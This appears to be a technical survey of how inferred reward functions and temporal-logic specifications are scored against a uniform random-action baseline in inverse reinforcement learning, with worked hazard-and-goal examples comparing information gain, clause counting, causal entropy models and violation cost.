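# Baselines for scoring how well an inferred rule explains demonstrated behaviour

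## Why a rule that fits the demonstrations may explain nothing

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour. In its original form, the observer looks for a reward function, a rule that gives a numerical value to each situation the agent can be in. More recent work looks instead for a specification, a rule that each sequence of behaviour either satisfies or violates. Engineers want such rules because showing a task is often easier than writing it down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving. They could drive competently but did not believe they could state a reward function for driving well. The problem also arises outside engineering. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a psychologist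 who wants to know what motivates a mouse, and a marketer who watches website visitors to learn what they would value.

A rule can fit the demonstrations without explaining them, because some rules fit any behaviour. Researchers therefore compare a rule's fit with the fit that a reference behaviour would achieve. The baseline is this reference behaviour or its score, and it most often comes from an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random.

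### Environments, policies and demonstrations

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, such as the squares of a grid, and a finite set of actions, such as a step north or east. For each state and action, it gives the probability of landing in each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on what the agent did earlier. A full MDP also includes a reward function, which is the unknown in inference problems. Amin and Singh call an MDP without a reward function an "environment".

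Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend this model by giving each state its own list of available actions and a set of labels, which are simple statements that are true or false in that state. One of their test environments is a vacuum-cleaning robot, whose state consists of the amount of dirt left in the room and the charge left in the battery. The robot can vacuum, dock, undock or wait, but once the battery is dead, only a single dummy action is available. The labels include "the room is clean" and "the battery is dead".

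A policy gives the probabilities with which the agent chooses each action in each situation. In the simplest case these probabilities depend only on the current state, though Kasenberg and Scheutz also allow policies that depend on everything the agent has done so far. An observer rarely sees the policy itself, only demonstrations, which are finite recorded sequences of states and actions. The cleaning robot supplied three demonstrations of ten steps each, all identical because nothing in that environment happens by chance. The robot started with three units of charge and five units of dirt on the floor. It vacuumed twice, went back to the dock to recharge, vacuumed twice more and recharged again. One unit of dirt was still on the floor when the recording stopped.

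### Specifications and reward functions

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, define a specification as a set: out of all possible sequences of a given length, it contains those that count as doing the task. Listing the sequences one by one would be hopeless, so researchers write specifications in a temporal logic, an ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not" with a few operators for time. Linear temporal logic, the version Kasenberg and Scheutz use, has four:

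- "Always p" holds if p is true now and at every later step.
- "Eventually p" holds if p is true now or at some later step.
- "Next p" holds if p is true at the following step.
- "p until q" holds if p stays true until q becomes true.

The operators can be combined, as in the rule that Kasenberg and Scheutz gave their cleaning robot, "always ((next vacuum) until room clean)", which means to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. Such combinations can express tasks that depend on history. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a grid on which a robot has to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. If it has stepped in water, it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. Whether it should step onto the recharging tile therefore depends on whether it is wet, which can't be determined from its position on the grid.

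A reward function ranks policies from better to worse, whereas a specification divides behaviour into two classes. The reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as large a total as it can over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted total, and a reward function fits the demonstrator when the demonstrator's policy is optimal under it.

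### Rules that fit everything

The rule "always true" applies the operator "always" to a statement that cannot be false, so every demonstration satisfies it. Demonstrations by an agent with the opposite aim would also satisfy it, and Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that random behaviour in the same environment does too. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues represent rules as sets of sequences. In those terms, "always true" is the set of all sequences, so it fits the demonstrations perfectly because it excludes nothing.

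Nobody would seriously propose this rule, but a search program might well return it, and other rules have the same problem. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that adding sequences to a specification can never lower the probability that the demonstrator satisfies it, nor the probability that random actions do. If an observer judges rules by fit alone, loosening a rule therefore never worsens its score and may improve it. The observer could loosen "never touch lava" to "touch lava at most once", then to "at most twice", and eventually the rule would give no information about the agent.

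Preferring simple rules does not help either. Kasenberg and Scheutz prefer the shorter of two formulas that do equally well, measuring length by the number of symbols. "Always true" has two symbols, the same number as "always good", which is the correct answer in their other test environment.

Reward functions have the same problem in the form of a constant reward. If every state is worth the same, then every policy earns the same total, and all of them are optimal, the demonstrator's included. The algebra is short. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Write R for the list of rewards, P for the table of probabilities of moving from state to state under the observed policy, and Pₐ for the same table if the agent took action a everywhere. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every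 action a,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP)⁻¹R is the discounted total the agent can expect from each state onwards, so the condition means that switching to another action never leads to better prospects. Now let every entry of R be the same number c. The prospects from every state are then c/(1 − γ), it makes no difference where the agent goes next, and the left side is zero for any policy in any environment.

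More data cannot rule out a constant reward. Amin and Singh give three reasons why an observer cannot identify an agent's reward function. One is rescaling, which is harmless because rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Another is that one environment may not be enough to distinguish two different reward functions, but an experimenter can overcome this by watching the agent in further, well-chosen environments. The third is that a constant reward is compatible with any behaviour, so even these further experiments cannot rule it out. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to identify the reward function only when it is not constant, and accept any answer when it is.

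This difficulty has been known since the field began. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace it to a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and note that it persists even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

### Comparing the fit with a reference

The remedy is to stop asking how well a rule fits the demonstrations and to ask how much better it fits them than it fits something else. In its general form:

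score of a rule = fit of the demonstrations − fit of the reference behaviour

Some scorers use a ratio or another measure of distance instead of the difference, and some count costs, so a lower score is better. Kasenberg and Scheutz, for example, subtract the cost of the uniform random policy under a rule from the cost of each demonstration under that rule, then add up the results. Measures of fit also vary. Fit can be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a specification, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare with the random share through a quantity they call information gain. It can be a violation cost, which grows with the number of time steps an observer would have to skip for the rule to hold. For a reward function, it can be accuracy in predicting the agent's actions, as in maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

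Empty rules lose their advantage whichever measure the scorer picks. "Always true" fits both the demonstrations and the reference perfectly, so the difference is zero. The difference is also zero under a constant reward, because the demonstrator and the reference both earn c/(1 − γ). A rule now scores well only if the demonstrations satisfy it and the reference behaviour tends not to. Loosening a rule also has a drawback, because the reference can satisfy the looser rule more easily.

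### How random actions became the reference

Comparisons with other policies came before the random-agent baseline. Many reward functions can make an expert's policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called "degeneracy". They proposed choosing the one that separates that policy most sharply from sub-optimal policies. As Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), when the observer knows the whole policy, the method maximizes the difference in value between the expert's action and the next best action, which serves as the baseline. It bounds the rewards, because otherwise scaling them all up would widen the gap without limit, and it also penalizes large rewards.

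If the observer has only demonstrations, the program compares the expert with a growing collection of policies, starting with one generated at random. It finds the reward function on which the expert most outperforms the collection, computes the best policy for that reward function, adds this policy to the collection and repeats. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is similar. In each round it looks for the reward function that maximises the margin by which the expert beats every earlier policy, and it stops once that margin is negligible. They warn that the procedure need not recover the expert's true reward function, since they guarantee only how well the resulting policy performs.

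These algorithms use randomness differently from the uniform random policy, which draws a new action at every step. They pick a whole policy at random once, and it may be "always go north", which then goes north at every step. This randomly chosen policy is also only a starting point. After a few rounds, the algorithms compare the expert with policies that are each optimal for an earlier guess at the reward. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore describe these two papers rather loosely when they write that inverse reinforcement learning typically works by maximally differentiating the demonstrations from random behaviour.

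They asked for formulas that the observed behaviour satisfies and random behaviour in the same environment does not. Random behaviour here is a fixed baseline in which every action available in a state is equally likely. A cleaning robot with four available actions takes each with probability 1/4. When its battery is dead, only the dummy action is available, so it takes that.

Kasenberg and Scheutz give no argument for this choice, but it has clear advantages. The policy exists in every environment with a finite list of actions, and obtaining it doesn't require training anything or recording a second group of agents. It is not directed at any goal, so the scorer does not introduce a guess about goals while trying to infer one. It also lets the scorer measure every candidate rule against the same policy, which the growing collections in the earlier algorithms did not allow.

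Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derived the same reference from the principle of maximum entropy, under which a modeller assumes nothing beyond the known facts. Here the one known fact is how often the demonstrator satisfies the rule. In the resulting model, the probability of a sequence is proportional to how likely the environment is to produce it given its actions, multiplied by an extra factor if the sequence satisfies the rule. Without that factor, the model describes an agent that acts uniformly at random. The random agent can therefore be read as the demonstrator with the rule removed, which seems to me a better reason for using it than convenience, although this choice still treats every sequence of actions as equally likely before the rule is taken into account.

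Further support comes from Cao and colleagues, who study agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied (entropy regularisation). If the reward is constant, such an agent has only the bonus to pursue, so it chooses uniformly among its actions when the same ones are available in every state. A constant reward therefore no longer fits every record of these agents' behaviour, and a record that departs from uniform choice is evidence against it.

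### A hazard and a goal

In a small example, an agent moves through an environment that contains a hazard and a goal. An observer has five demonstrations, and in all of them the agent avoids the hazard and reaches the goal. Reaching the goal does not end the run, so each demonstration lasts the full ten steps.

An agent that picks its actions uniformly at random has a 10% chance of touching the hazard at each step and a 5% chance of reaching the goal, wherever it is and whatever happened before. In real environments these chances vary, since a robot beside a pool of lava is more likely to fall in than one across the room. Keeping them constant makes it possible to work out by hand, without a map of the grid, how the random agent is likely to fare.

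The observer considers two rules, "never touch the hazard" ("always not hazard" in temporal logic) and "reach the goal at least once" ("eventually goal"). All five demonstrations satisfy both, so on fit alone the two rules tie with each other and with "always true".

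## Scoring a pass-or-fail rule against random actions

To choose between the two rules in the example, the observer needs to know how often random behaviour would satisfy each one over the same ten steps. The random agent avoids the hazard with probability 0.9 at each step, so it avoids it for all ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. It misses the goal with probability 0.95 at each step, so it reaches the goal at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.401. The random agent is slightly less likely to avoid the hazard than to reach the goal, so five demonstrations of avoiding the hazard are slightly better evidence of an aim than five of reaching the goal.

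Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues turned this intuition into a score called information gain over random actions, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2018. It uses two numbers for each rule. The observed satisfaction rate, p, is the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule. The random satisfaction rate, q, is the probability that the uniform random policy satisfies it in the same environment.

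### From a model of the demonstrator to a score

To judge a rule, the observer asks how probable the demonstrations would be if the agent were trying to satisfy it. The maximum entropy model from the previous section gives each sequence ξ the probability

Pr(ξ) = w(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z

Here w(ξ) is the product of the environment's transition probabilities along the sequence, φ(ξ) is 1 if the sequence satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. λ sets how strongly the model favours sequences that satisfy the rule. The observer chooses λ so that the modelled agent satisfies the rule with probability p, the same as the demonstrator.

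Because φ takes only two values, every satisfying sequence gets the same boost, and the observer can solve for λ and Z by hand. If r(ξ) is the probability that the uniform random policy produces the sequence, the solution is

Pr(ξ) = r(ξ) · p/q if ξ satisfies the rule

Pr(ξ) = r(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if ξ violates it

The model starts with the probability of each sequence under random actions. It scales the probabilities of the sequences that satisfy the rule so that they total p, and scales the others so that they total 1 − p. The proportions within each group stay the same. Under the hazard rule, where p is 1 and q is 0.349, every safe sequence becomes 2.87 times as probable as under random actions, and every sequence that touches the hazard gets probability zero.

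The derivation assumes that the same actions are available in every state, so it would not hold exactly for the cleaning robot, which has only a dummy action once its battery is dead. The model gives equal weight to whole sequences of actions, which makes a dead battery less likely than under a policy that picks a random action at each step.

For n independent demonstrations, the observer multiplies their probabilities and takes the logarithm. The terms r(ξ) are the same for every rule, so they drop out of the comparison and leave

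score = n · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Any term multiplied by zero counts as zero. The whole score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the demonstrations are under the model than under random actions. The rule "always true" has p = q = 1, so it scores zero.

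When every demonstration satisfies the rule, the formula simplifies to n ln(1/q). The hazard rule then scores 5 × ln(1/0.349), about 5.27 nats, and the goal rule scores 5 × ln(1/0.401), about 4.57 nats. The hazard rule makes the demonstrations about 194 times as probable as random actions do, and the goal rule makes them about 96 times as probable. An observer who found the two rules equally plausible beforehand should now consider the hazard rule twice as probable as the goal rule. This mild preference applies to ten-step runs, and both random rates would change over a longer run.

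The score also allows for mistakes. If one of the five demonstrations had touched the hazard, p would fall to 0.8 and the score to 2.14 nats, but the rule would still be a candidate. Another rule that fits only four of the five demonstrations could still score the original 5.27 nats if random behaviour satisfied it about 15% of the time.

### A rule and its opposite

The formula on its own gives a rule and its negation the same score, because negating a rule replaces p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q, which only swaps the formula's two terms. For example, "Touch the hazard at least once" fits none of the demonstrations, and the random agent satisfies it with probability 0.651. With p = 0 and q = 0.651, the formula gives 5 × ln(1/0.349), which is 5.27 nats again. The divergence measures how far the demonstrator's rate is from the random rate, but not whether it is higher or lower.

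Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by assuming that a demonstrator does at least as well as random actions at whatever it is trying to do. A rule with p below q gets probability zero, and all others start out equally probable. The demonstrator touched the hazard less often than the random agent would, so the rule "touch the hazard at least once" gets probability zero.

This assumption is sensible for a competent demonstrator with a decent number of recorded attempts, but much riskier with one or two. If the only demonstration is one where the agent slipped and failed, p is zero, and the condition excludes the true rule even if the agent was clearly trying to follow it.

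### Computing the random satisfaction rate

The observed rate is easy to compute by checking each demonstration against the rule. The random rate is harder. In the example, q is a one-line calculation, but in most environments it depends on the map, the starting point and how the rule links events over time. Computing it exactly is #P-complete in general, which puts it among counting problems with no known fast general method.

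The simplest way to estimate q is to simulate the uniform random policy many times and take the fraction of runs that satisfy the rule. This Monte Carlo estimate works well for common outcomes. At a true rate of 0.349, 1,000 runs give a standard error of 0.015, and an error of that size shifts the score by about 0.04 nats per demonstration. Sampling error can still matter when two rules have similar scores. If a scorer estimates the hazard and goal rates from separate batches of 1,000 runs, the 0.70-nat gap between the two rules has a standard error of about 0.29 nats.

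Rare outcomes are a bigger problem, because the score depends on the logarithm of q and therefore on the relative error in q. With a true rate of 0.005, 1,000 runs yield about 5 successes, give or take 2.2, which is an error of roughly 0.45 nats per demonstration, or more than 2 nats over five. The error is also lopsided. A batch with two successes overstates the score by 0.92 nats per demonstration, while a batch with eight understates it by 0.47. About one batch in 150 contains no successes at all. The estimate of q is then zero, the score is infinite, and a program that looks for the highest score will return that rule.

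A scorer who gets zero successes should report a bound instead. Zero successes in 1,000 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate up to about 0.003, so the scorer can claim at most about 5.8 nats per demonstration. More runs help, but the number needed grows quickly as the true rate falls. Reducing the error to 0.1 nats per demonstration takes about 20,000 runs at a rate of 0.005 and 100 million at a rate of one in a million. The rules that can score highest are those with very low random success rates, so their scores are the hardest to estimate accurately.

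Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used simulation for a rough first estimate, then computed exact values by counting with binary decision diagrams. On a grid with four moves, each move can be recorded in two bits, so ten moves become twenty yes-or-no questions with about a million possible sets of answers. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that goes through these questions in order and ends in "satisfied" or "violated". It merges branches that continue in the same way and skips questions that can no longer affect the result. For instance, once the robot has touched lava, its remaining moves can't change the fact that it violated the rule "never touch lava". The program counts the sets of answers that end in "satisfied" and divides by the total.

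Chance events are encoded as additional bits, so a slip with probability 1/32 corresponds to five fair coins all landing heads. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) proved in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that, for a given environment and rule, the size of such a diagram grows at most linearly with the number of time steps, while the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. However, the scorer needs a complete model of the environment in terms of bits, whereas simulation only needs a version of the environment that can be run.

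### Why the strictest rule scores highest

Two rules are nested if every sequence that satisfies the stricter one also satisfies the looser one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that among nested rules satisfied by the same demonstrations, none scores higher than the strictest. The observed rate p is the same for all of them, so only q can differ. Random behaviour cannot satisfy a stricter rule more often than a looser one, and the score falls as q rises towards p. (The lemma about the falling score has its inequality printed the wrong way round, but the proof below it is correct.)

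In the example, the observer could join the two rules into one, "never touch the hazard and reach the goal". If no single step can reach both the hazard and the goal, the random agent satisfies the joint rule with probability 0.9¹⁰ − 0.85¹⁰, or 0.152. All five demonstrations satisfy it, so it scores 9.43 nats, well above either rule alone.

The theorem reduces the computation needed to search for the best rule. With five demonstrations, the observed rate can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one fifth, and only the strictest rule at each value can score highest. A chain of nested rules therefore needs only six calculations of q, however long it is. Larger sets of candidates branch because many pairs of rules are not nested. To search these sets, the program starts with the rule that nothing satisfies, works towards looser ones, and computes q only when loosening a rule allows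 another demonstration to satisfy it.

One test of this search used the grid with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles. The robot started with two requirements, to recharge and to avoid lava. A human operator gave five demonstrations to convey a third, that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. Each candidate combined the two known requirements with one formula from a small grammar over the four tile colours. Removing the formulas that nothing could satisfy left 930 candidates, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava".

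The program computed the random rate for 172 of the 930 candidate rules, about 18%, and finished in about 95 seconds. It returned exactly the intended requirement: if the robot has been in water and is now on a recharging tile, it has visited a drying tile and has not been back in the water since. Calculating q exactly took 0.4 seconds on average, so the baseline took about 70 of the 95 seconds. Picking the right rule out of 930 from five demonstrations is a good result, but this was only one grid, and the correct rule was among the candidates from the start.

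That last condition matters a great deal because, by the theorem, the strictest rule that all demonstrations satisfy scores highest, and that rule admits only those demonstrations. On a grid with four moves and no chance events, the random agent produces one of five given ten-step sequences with probability 5/4¹⁰, about five in a million. The rule "do exactly what one of these five runs did" would score about 61 nats, against 9.43 for the joint rule in the example. It is useless as an account of the agent's aim because it doesn't specify what the agent would do from another starting point.

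This is overfitting, and the random baseline does not prevent it. Comparing rules with random actions removes the advantage of empty rules, but it also favours rules that almost nothing satisfies. Preventing overfitting therefore requires limiting the set of candidate rules. In the grid experiment, the grammar provided this limit, since no short formula about tile colours can specify a particular path. Allowing formulas of any length would remove this protection. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia later described good prior probabilities, which make some rules less plausible than others before any data come in, as essential to avoid overfitting, but they left open how to set them.

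### Counting clauses instead of measuring the baseline

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, by Shah, Kamath and colleagues at the same 2018 conference, gives stricter rules more credit without computing how often random actions would satisfy them. It builds each rule by joining clauses with "and". A clause can require that a condition always holds, that the agent eventually completes a subtask, or that it completes one subtask before another.

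A rule with N clauses has 2ᴺ possible combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes the whole rule true. Shah and colleagues treat all combinations as equally likely without other information. A demonstration that satisfies the rule therefore gets a likelihood proportional to 2ᴺ, and a demonstration that violates it gets a small fixed value. They set this value so that one violation cancels the support of four satisfying demonstrations.

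Each extra clause that the demonstrations satisfy thus doubles the likelihood of each demonstration, adding ln 2 (0.69 nats) to its log-likelihood. Information gain would give the same result if random behaviour satisfied each clause half the time, independently of the others. The two methods disagree when this assumption is far from true. The table compares them for rules that all five demonstrations satisfy, with the rule "always true" scored as zero.

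| Rule | Random satisfaction rate | Information gain (nats) | Shah and colleagues (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never touch the hazard | 0.349 | 5.27 | 3.47 |
| Reach the goal at least once | 0.401 | 4.57 | 3.47 |
| Both | 0.152 | 9.43 | 6.93 |
| One clause that few behaviours satisfy | 0.005 | 26.49 | 3.47 |
| One clause that nearly all behaviours satisfy | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.47 |

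The last two rows show the weakness of this approach. A rule that requires reaching a remote corner, which a random agent finds once in 200 runs, scores no higher than a rule that requires avoiding a place the random agent would hardly ever visit anyway. An observer could also raise a rule's likelihood by adding clauses that are almost always true. The prior does not penalise this, because Shah and colleagues include each candidate "always" and "eventually" clause with probability 0.8.

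They accept this because the probability of a demonstration depends on the environment and the agent, and they wanted a likelihood that works when the observer knows neither. It can handle a task such as setting a dinner table, one of their tests, where nobody has a model of all the ways random movements might scatter the dishes.

Their experiments also compared the clause-counting likelihood with a simpler one that measures only fit, giving every satisfied rule the same value however strict it is. In one test, a simulated agent visited four points in a fixed order while avoiding five threats placed at random for each demonstration. The simpler likelihood favoured simple, uninformative formulas that all the demonstrations satisfied. Clause counting came closer to the complete rule and concentrated on fewer candidates as demonstrations accumulated. Even a crude reward for strictness is therefore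 better than none, at least when most of the candidate clauses have some content.

In a second test, the agent had to visit three of five points in order and could visit the other two at any time. With ten or more demonstrations, the correct formula was among the five most probable. The later *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) keeps the same likelihood for acceptable demonstrations but can also learn from examples labelled unacceptable. These examples count directly against rules that are too loose, which reduces the need for a baseline, but someone has to supply and label them.

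### When outcomes depend on luck

The 2018 model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues raises the probability of every successful sequence by the same factor, whether the agent succeeded through good choices or luck. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that the model therefore suits only environments without chance, or agents that fix all their actions in advance. In other cases, it describes an overly optimistic agent whose choices depend on outcomes that have not happened yet.

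Suppose a robot has two ways to reach a goal. Crossing a bridge works 90% of the time and jumping a gap works 10% of the time. A random agent picks each half the time and succeeds in half of its runs, so q is 0.5. The demonstrator succeeds in 80% of its runs. The 2018 model multiplies the probability of every success by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and of every failure by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The resulting agent jumps 26% of the time and lands 31% of its jumps, although only 10% of jumps succeed in the real environment. With the real odds, an agent would have to take the bridge 87.5% of the time to succeed in 80% of its runs.

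Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replace the model with one based on maximum causal entropy, which changes the agent's choices and leaves the odds of the environment alone. The calculation works backwards from the end of a run:

- A finished run is worth θ if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not.
- Before a chance event, the value is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their real probabilities.
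- Before a choice, each action a has a value Q(a), and the value of the situation is V = ln Σ exp(Q(a)), a smoothed version of the maximum.
- The agent picks action a with probability exp(Q(a) − V).

Here θ serves the same purpose as λ did before. The scorer adjusts it until the modelled agent satisfies the rule as often as the demonstrator does. In the bridge example, a θ of about 2.43 gives the required 87.5%.

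Random actions remain the reference. The model for "always true" chooses uniformly among the actions, and the score of any other rule is the logarithm of the demonstrations' probability under that rule divided by their probability under "always true". p and q alone no longer determine the score, which depends on the actions in the demonstrations. Two sets of demonstrations with the same success rate can therefore receive different scores, and a failed attempt can count in favour of the rule it failed to satisfy.

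This was tested on a grid where the agent slips to the left with probability 1/32. The test used six demonstrations of the task with lava, water and recharging, one of which failed because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The complete task had the highest relative log-likelihood, 27. Dropping the ban on lava, which leaves the rule to recharge but never while wet, lowered the score to 15, and recharging alone scored 5. Avoiding lava alone scored −22, far worse than random actions, even though the agent was trying to avoid it. Information gain cannot be negative, but this score can, because the model predicts particular moves. An agent trying only to avoid lava would presumably have kept well away from it instead of heading for the recharging tiles.

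A direct comparison of the two models used a single demonstration in which the agent was heading for the recharging tile, slipped and failed. The satisfaction rate was set by hand to 0.9, since the rate observed from one failed demonstration was useless. The causal model gave the true task more than three times the likelihood of random actions or either of the two simpler rules. The 2018 model ranked the true task last and rated random actions as a better explanation than any of the rules. This was unavoidable because its formula gives a failed demonstration a score of (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is below 1 whenever p exceeds q, no matter how hard the agent tried.

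The causal version is the better choice for environments with any real randomness. It takes more computation, because the scorer must compute a policy for every rule instead of a single rate, but building each rule's decision diagram in the six-demonstration test took at most two seconds. The grids were small, however, and the authors call the examples toys.

### Putting a price on complicated rules

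Neither model settles the problem of overfitting. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, address it by charging each rule for its length. They write rules as automata, small machines that read a sequence of tile colours and end by accepting or rejecting it, and they look for the automaton with the lowest total of

length of its description + θ · surprise

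Surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the causal model gives to the demonstrations, and θ here is a weight, set to 1. This total penalises an automaton that memorises five paths for the description they require. A rule must now raise the probability of the demonstrations enough to offset its own complexity.

With only one or two demonstrations on an 8-by-8 grid, the program found that the agent had to visit a drying tile between water and recharging. When it was given the rules about recharging and lava, it needed fewer than six rounds of search to find a probable automaton. The authors steered the search away from automata that count steps by deleting blank tiles from the examples and collapsing runs of the same colour. The automata it found differed from the true one in places, mostly over what the agent may do after recharging. These differences hardly affected behaviour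 within the 15 steps allowed, so the demonstrations contained almost no evidence about them. The authors consider this a basic limit. If no lava appears on the grid, for example, nobody can learn from the demonstrations that the agent avoids it.

*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends the search for rules to environments governed by chance, and *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) extends it to learning through queries. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with records corrupted by faulty sensors or lost data. For each record, the method generates a group of sequences that differ from it in a few places, then looks for a minimal formula that agrees with at least one sequence in each group. In the paper's tests,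 this came closer to the true formulas than existing methods did. Preferring small formulas guards against memorising the data, but it does not measure how easily random behaviour would satisfy the result, so a scorer would still have to compute q to find that out.

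## Scoring partial violations against random actions

Information gain treats every demonstration as either a success or a failure. An agent that touches the hazard once in a thousand steps fails the rule "never touch the hazard", and so does an agent that sits in the hazard the whole time. To distinguish these agents, Kasenberg and Scheutz replaced pass or fail with the violation cost, again measured against the uniform random policy.

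Formulas in linear temporal logic describe infinite sequences, which makes pass-or-fail scoring worse. An agent with a fixed chance of a lapse at each step, however small, is certain to break an "always" rule eventually, so its probability of satisfying the rule is zero, the same as the random agent's.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, encountered a similar problem in planning. Their cleaning robot had to keep every room clean and avoid damage to itself, among other rules, while a person kept making new messes. If the robot can't obey all its rules together, every policy has zero probability of doing so, and a planner that maximises this probability can't distinguish between policies. They therefore let the robot suspend a rule for a step, with a penalty that depends on the rule's importance. The violation cost scores behaviour in the same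 way, with a penalty of one per suspended step before discounting.

### The cheapest set of steps to skip

The violation cost of an infinite sequence τ under a rule φ is

Viol(τ) = min Σ γᵗ, summed over the steps t in N

where N is a set of time steps to skip, and the minimum is over all sets whose removal leaves a sequence that satisfies φ. Steps count from 0, and the discount factor γ makes a later skip cost less than an earlier one. A sequence that satisfies the rule costs nothing. Skipping every step costs 1/(1 − γ), which is the maximum.

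With γ = 0.95, an agent that touches the hazard only at step 3 has a violation cost of 0.95³, or 0.857, under the rule "never touch the hazard". An agent that touches it at every step has the maximum cost, which is 20.

For this rule, the steps to skip are obvious. The minimum matters more when a rule links several events, like the rule that a wet robot must dry off before it recharges. Suppose a robot breaks that rule as follows and never recharges again:

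| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile | floor | water | floor | recharging | floor |
| Cost of skipping the step | 1 | 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.857 | – |

The observer can repair this sequence by skipping the water, so that the robot never got wet, or by skipping the recharging. Skipping the recharging adds less to the violation cost because it comes later, so the violation cost is 0.857. If the robot had stayed on the recharging tile forever, skipping all of those steps would add 17.1, so the observer would skip the water instead, for a violation cost of 0.95.

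Signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic for continuous measurements, has a different graded score called robustness. Robustness is the signed distance between a sequence and the nearest boundary between satisfying and violating the rule. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) ranks demonstrations by a weighted sum of their robustness values under user-supplied rules, without subtracting the score that random actions would achieve.

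### Computing the cost of random actions

To find the random policy's expected cost, the scorer first translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. The automaton changes state as it reads each step's labels, and it accepts or rejects an infinite sequence according to which states it visits infinitely often. The scorer then runs the automaton alongside the environment. Each combined state (s, q) pairs the agent's situation s with the automaton's state q, which stores the information from earlier steps that is needed to evaluate the rule, such as whether the robot is wet.

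At each step the scorer has two options. "Keep" lets the automaton read the new situation as usual and adds no penalty. "Skip" leaves the automaton in its current state and adds a penalty of 1. The scorer chooses after receiving the new situation, and an extra starting state lets it skip step 0 as well.

Keeping every step would always be free if nothing penalised the violations that follow. The method therefore looks for dead ends, which are combined states from which the automaton can no longer accept. It fixes their cost at the maximum, 1/(1 − γ). For all other states it repeats a Bellman update, which recalculates the cost of each state from the costs of the states that may follow:

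V(s, q) ← Σₐ π(a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · min{1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, q′)}

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy picks action a, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and q′ is the state the automaton moves to if it reads s′. The first option in the braces is to skip and the second is to keep.

The hazard example can be worked out by hand. The random agent touches the hazard with probability 0.1 at each step, and the scorer skips each such step because keeping it would lead to a dead end. The random agent's cost therefore satisfies V = 0.95V + 0.1, which gives V = 2. A demonstration that avoids the hazard for ten steps has no violation cost over those steps, but Kasenberg and Scheutz assume random actions after the last observed step, which adds 0.95¹⁰ × 2, or 1.20. The net violation cost is 1.20 − 2, about −0.80, and five such demonstrations total −4.0. Lower is better,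 and zero means no better than random. If one of these demonstrations had touched the hazard at step 3, its net cost would be +0.05, which is close to zero because random actions also touch the hazard once in ten steps on average.

The rule "reach the goal at least once" does much worse under violation cost than under information gain. A random agent with a 5% chance of reaching the goal at each step is certain to reach it eventually, so nothing has to be skipped and its violation cost is zero. The demonstrator's cost is also zero, so the rule has the same net cost as "always true", although its information gain from five demonstrations was 4.57 nats. Violation cost doesn't penalise slowness, so it is a poor measure for a one-off achievement that random behaviour would eventually reach. It is better suited to rules about what an agent keeps doing or keeps avoiding.

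### What happened and what the agent was trying to do

Kasenberg and Scheutz define two versions of the score. The state-based version uses only the states the demonstrator visited. For each demonstration, it chooses which steps to skip so as to minimise the total cost, which includes the expected cost of the random continuation. It then sums these minimum costs over all m demonstrations and subtracts m times the random policy's cost.

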